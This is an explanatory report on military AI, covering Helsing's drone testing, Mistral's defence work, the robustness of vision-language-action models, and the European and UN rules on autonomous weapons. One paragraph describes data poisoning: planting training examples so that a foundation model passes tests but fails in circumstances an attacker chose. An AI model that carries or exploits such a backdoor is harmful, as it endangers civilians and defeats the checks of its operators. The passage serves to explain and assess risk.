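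Fink's approach to testing is statistical. A neural network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can run it through large sets of cases and require a minimum score. This method is sound for known conditions, but a camera in flight hardly ever delivers the same picture twice. The value of a high score therefore depends on the test cases, which are scarce. As Class notes, nobody can download a dataset of Russian tank signatures. Helsing relies heavily on simulation built from real flights. Co-founder Niklas Köhler told journalists that the company had destroyed about 30 drones a week for around two years, according to UAS Vision. A simulator can test endless variations in wind and light, but only the camouflage and decoys its designers thought of.

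### Foundation models and VLAs

None of these results is known to involve a Mistral model. Resilience Media reported in July 2025 that much of the work with Mistral was happening in Area 9, Helsing's research division, but few questions about the division could be answered on the record. In early 2026, Fink still complained that the best vision-language models had prohibitive licence terms or origins unsuitable for defence, a problem the Mistral partnership might have been expected to solve. The evidence on such models in military use therefore comes from elsewhere, and much of it is argument or laboratory work.

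Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made an influential case against military use of commercial foundation models in *Mind the Gap* (2024), a few months before the Mistral deal. They argued that policymakers worried about AI helping to make biological or nuclear weapons had neglected how armed forces were already using commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They also argued that personal data in the training material could be used for those purposes, and that the models would give adversaries new ways to attack military systems. They concluded that armed forces might have to keep their systems separate from commercial foundation models. Models have improved greatly since, which weakens objections based on how often they err but does much less to answer those about training data and security.

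Later criticism has focused more on the people who check the AI's output. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that the main failure is not technological. They write that human oversight of AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran meets the requirement for a human in the loop only in name, because automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion) and the systems' opacity undermine it. Helsing's own list of fatigue, workload and perceived reliability is consistent with this argument.

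A single verdict on "AI in targeting" would still be too broad. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists tasks that AI tools support, from combining intelligence to estimating collateral damage and assessing a strike afterwards, and notes that the degree of automation differs between them. A faulty estimate of how many civilians are in a building is more dangerous than a faulty summary of a patrol report, because an analyst can check the summary against the original report, but the officer approving the strike may have nothing to check the estimate against.

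For VLAs, the models Mistral and Helsing said they would build, the most relevant tests concern small changes in the surroundings. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) tested models that did well on a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks while varying seven things, including the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction. With modest changes to the camera position or the starting position, success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, and further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. They had apparently learned which movement usually went with which scene.

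The percentages do not apply to drones. A robot arm in these tasks views a table through a fixed camera, whereas a drone's camera moves, so its developers would have to train for changing views from the start. Newer models may also perform better. But a good score can be misleading for a drone as well. If a test range contains one white van, a VLA told to follow the white van can pass without using the instruction. An examiner has to put two vans in view, change the instruction and see whether the drone changes course. The promise of natural communication with operators depends on passing that kind of test, and neither company has published one.

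Attackers can also sabotage a model deliberately through data poisoning, planting misleading examples in its training data so that it behaves normally in most tests but wrongly in circumstances they chose. Foundation models are more exposed than narrow recognition models because developers collect much of their training data from public sources and cannot inspect it all. Helsing reduces its exposure by gathering some of its own sensor data, but this does not help with a language model that another company has already trained. French control of the servers would not help either, because the flaw would already be in the weights. If the weights are open, a ministry can at least test for such flaws itself, although an adversary can also download the model and look for weaknesses.

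## Who sets the limits: companies, armed forces or the law

A ministry that holds a model's weights can check them for planted flaws, but buying the model does not oblige it to do so, or to keep a flawed model out of a weapon. Arthur Mensch thinks elected governments should make such decisions, while Anthropic has tried to reserve some of them for the supplier. Pope Leo XIV and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want binding rules that neither an army nor its suppliers could waive.

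### Mensch's case for leaving use to the state

At the May hearing, Philippe Latombe, who chairs the French inquiry, asked Mensch what ethical limits Mistral had set itself in defence, and mentioned Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Mensch replied that Mistral claims no right to oversee how the armed forces ministry ultimately uses its products. He said the army decides because it has democratic legitimacy that a company lacks, and that Mistral owes the army advice on how the tools work and how reliable they are.

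Mensch was blunter in an interview on 28 May. "Who are we to tell soldiers" what they may do, he asked in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), and he called people who disagree "ideologues". He did accept responsibility for choosing whom to work with. AFP put defence at 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, a figure Mensch had not given the deputies, and listed the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg as customers.

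There is a good argument for letting governments rather than companies set the limits. Voters can dismiss a government that misuses a weapon, but not Mistral's board. A supplier that could withdraw a tool during an operation would also pose the danger that Mensch sees in foreign suppliers. An army that has just freed itself from the risk of being cut off by Washington has little reason to accept the same risk from a company in Paris.

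The argument is weaker for Singapore, where the same party has governed since 1959, than for France. For sales to Singapore, the limits have to come more from the choice of customer and the French export licence.

Mistral also shapes how armies use its models, even if it doesn't claim a say. Mensch told AFP that guardrails stop the models from "taking unreasonable actions", and someone at Mistral has to decide what counts as unreasonable. He told the deputies that people are a little lazy and think less the more a machine does for them, so about ten designers work on keeping users alert and informed. If an intelligence summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the others, part of the officer's decision has been made before he or she reads it, without any minister having chosen that.

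### Anthropic's terms of use

According to AFP, Anthropic tried to bar the American government from using its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This led to a legal fight with the Pentagon, although tensions had eased somewhat by late May.

A developer usually knows better than the buyer where its model fails, and it can write a limit into a contract within weeks, while a treaty takes years. If the law doesn't cover a particular use, the supplier's refusal may be the only limit on it. The case for supplier limits is strongest for mass surveillance, because a government that spies on its own population can hardly argue that the population's consent makes outside checks unnecessary.

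A supplier's terms bind only its own customers. AFP names Google DeepMind among the competitors that the US government has chosen for defence contracts, and its staff have protested against sales to Israeli and US forces. A company can also drop its terms when it needs the revenue.

Sovereign AI also makes limits harder to enforce. A provider that hosts its model may notice a forbidden use and can cut it off, but it loses both abilities when it hands over the weights. Handing them over would protect a French headquarters from an order like the one of 12 June, but it also leaves Mistral with no practical way to stop a use it objects to. Mensch treats this as a selling point and guarantees customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". Any restraint on those customers must therefore come from their own institutions and the law.

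### The Pope, the campaigners and Mensch's reply

Pope Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026), it calls for the disarmament of AI and sets three requirements for autonomous weapons: people must be able to trace each decision, humans must keep meaningful control over lethal action, and states must agree international rules to slow the arms race. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty. *Box V* (2026), its March statement to government experts, welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

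The case for outside rules is that looser limits give governments a military advantage and suppliers more sales, so neither is well placed to set the limits alone. Rules that bind both sides in a war would also reduce each side's fear of losing because it was more careful.

Mensch answered the Pope three days after the encyclical appeared. "We're all for peace," he said, but Europe's adversaries use AI, and while they remain a threat "we do need to have our own capabilities". The Next Web observes that the two men do not strictly contradict each other, because both accept self-defence.

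Mensch's reply counters a demand to give up military AI, but it is much weaker against the demands for traceability and human control, because an army can fly AI-guided drones, log every decision and still require a person to approve each strike. The reply would apply to those demands only if control itself made an army lose battles, for instance because jamming cut the link to the person who had to approve a strike. Helsing's Simon Brünjes raised that possibility for a full-scale war. But it is also a reason to want Russia in a treaty, which Mensch does not discuss in the remarks The Next Web quotes.

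### What European law leaves out

Mensch told the deputies that Mistral works within a framework that has democratic legitimacy. The EU's AI Act is the obvious candidate for that framework, but it contains almost nothing on military use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not the user has modified them and whether that user is an army or a company.

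Whether the AI Act applies therefore depends on the system's purpose. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, notes that the Act may apply again if the same system is also used for border management or law enforcement. CMS links the defence exclusion to the division of powers in the EU, where defence and national security remain largely a matter for member states.

Article 2(3) refers to systems, meaning finished applications. The Act regulates general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. A developer that sells such a model on the EU's civilian market must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A free and open licence removes the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk as the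 Act defines it.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At a plausible 10^15 useful operations a second each, the 3,800 processors that trained Mistral Large 4 would pass that threshold in about a month. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties would apply to a model that Mistral sells to banks, even if it also sold the model to an army. It is less clear whether they apply to a model trained only for an army, because the article does not mention models. None of the duties requires anyone to measure how often a model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one.

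Mensch complained at the hearing about overlapping European rules, including the AI Act, and said Mistral's compliance team had five people. Complying with those rules does not protect against the military uses that he leaves to the state.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to national security activities, but they must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions when carrying them out.

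The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research, imposes a limit. According to CMS, an autonomous weapon qualifies for money only if people keep meaningful control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against individuals. The condition matters because the 2024 round provided close to €1 billion for 62 projects. However, it does not apply to weapons that a state buys from its own budget, as Germany is doing with the HX-2. It also covers only strikes on people, so a drone that hunts empty radar stations by itself could qualify, and the wording leaves unclear whether attacking a crewed tank counts as a strike on people.

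### The rules on attacks and on new weapons

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has no military exemption because its purpose is to regulate war. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both France and Germany. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires whoever plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target proves not to be military.

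The duty to call off an attack matters for the HX-2 because published accounts describe no recall command once the pilot has confirmed a target. If it has none, a commander would have to allow for that before launch, for instance by keeping the drone away from busy roads. The lack of a recall command would not make the drone unlawful, since artillery shells cannot be recalled either.

The treaty sets no maximum error rate for weapons and does not require a person to approve each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with these conventions, interprets it more strictly. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that an army may not use an autonomous weapon whose effects it cannot anticipate and limit, and ties this to predictability and to tests in realistic and varied conditions.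 On that reading, an army that has tested target recognition only on a clear range in summer does not know enough to use it in fog.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This weapons review is separate from Germany's qualification tests, which check whether the drone works, but it requires some of the same data, above all the rate of false identifications. The state conducts the review itself and does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

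The article dates from 1977 and does not mention software updates. CMS advises a fresh review whenever a system's functions change materially. That test is hard to apply to a neural network, because engineers can retrain it overnight to recognise a new type of truck, and it may then make different mistakes even though its nominal function is the same.

If a strike goes wrong, the state is responsible for what its forces did, but identifying a guilty individual is harder. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* names three candidates: the commander who authorised the weapon, the soldier who configured the mission and possibly the company that wrote the software. War crimes generally require intent or something near it, so an officer who trusted a bad tool in good faith may not be guilty of any crime. Mensch's duty to advise could matter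 a good deal, because a commander who had the error rate in writing before the strike could not plead ignorance of it. Mensch did not tell the deputies whether Mistral puts its advice in writing.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose Mistral sold one vision-language model to a French grid operator, an army headquarters and a maker of loitering munitions.

The grid operator's drone photographs pylons, and the model marks cracked insulators for an engineer to check. Mistral has the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the Act also covers the finished system. That system probably isn't high-risk under the Act if it only reports damage, but it probably would be if it cut the current by itself as a safety measure. It would then be subject to requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Data protection law also applies if the pictures show people in their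 gardens.

In the headquarters, the model summarises patrol reports and intercepted messages. The AI Act no longer covers the system, and the Council of Europe's convention does not either. Data protection law may still apply. An officer who uses a summary to plan an attack has a duty to verify the target. It is unclear whether anyone has to review the software, because a program that writes summaries does not look like a weapon. CMS thinks a state should review any AI that affects targeting decisions, but a ministry could disagree by pointing to the word "weapon" in Article 36.

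The software's job can also change without a new purchase, modification or review. The officer might ask on Monday for a summary of the night's reports and on Thursday for every building that the reports link to an enemy command post, and by that evening the second answer could be in use as a list of targets. This is the widest of the three gaps, and it lies close to what Mistral sells. Mensch told AFP that the company's agents are "very useful in a military headquarters".

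In the munition, the model finds the target and steers towards it. The state must carry out a weapons review, and all the rules on attacks apply. If the Defence Fund paid for the development, its condition on strikes against people also applies. Outside the Fund, neither European nor international law expressly requires the designer to keep the pilot's approval step in the software. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The munition would meet that definition if an update removed the approval step. A new review might catch the change, but the public would probably not learn of it.

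Mensch's argument is therefore stronger for the munition than for the headquarters, although the munition sounds more alarming. In both cases, the argument depends on the state examining itself.

### Geneva, November 2026

States are trying to write a specific rule for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states that already restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so even a successful agreement would not cover an AI model that only writes summaries for a headquarters.

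Government experts spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. France and Germany have long favoured a two-tier approach. In a 2022 working paper with five other European states, they proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. Both also joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made on behalf of 39 member states. Including three observers, 42 states were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Britain, Poland and the three Baltic states were not among them.

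By July 2026 the draft contained the rule against unpredictable weapons and required human judgement and control, as well as testing. The ICRC backed it as a basis for negotiation but also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To explain the second proposal, it gave the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but is back on its ordinary route by the time the weapon strikes.

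The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to be free to choose its own form of human control. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

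The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and a group of experts is to report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico, notes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They did not get these negotiations, although the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows the support for a binding instrument halfway through the week. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks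 aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) was somewhat encouraged that a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, "remains a possibility".

Russia did the most to obstruct the week's talks. It objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States asked for five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. These states did not have to use their own vetoes because Russia had used its veto. Since the United States was also opposed, a binding mandate would probably have failed even if Russia had not attended.

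The Europeans were divided. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, which is compatible with its earlier two-tier approach. Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Neither position explicitly contradicts the 2025 statement, but both fall short of what Austria, Belgium and Ireland were asking for. Those three countries and Brazil softened their demands in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

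Some observers and former military officials now suggest negotiating outside the convention, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). States did this for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Russia, China and the United States never joined. Such a treaty could bind France and Germany but not Russia, and Mensch's reply to the Pope would be a much stronger objection to it than to a treaty that includes everyone.
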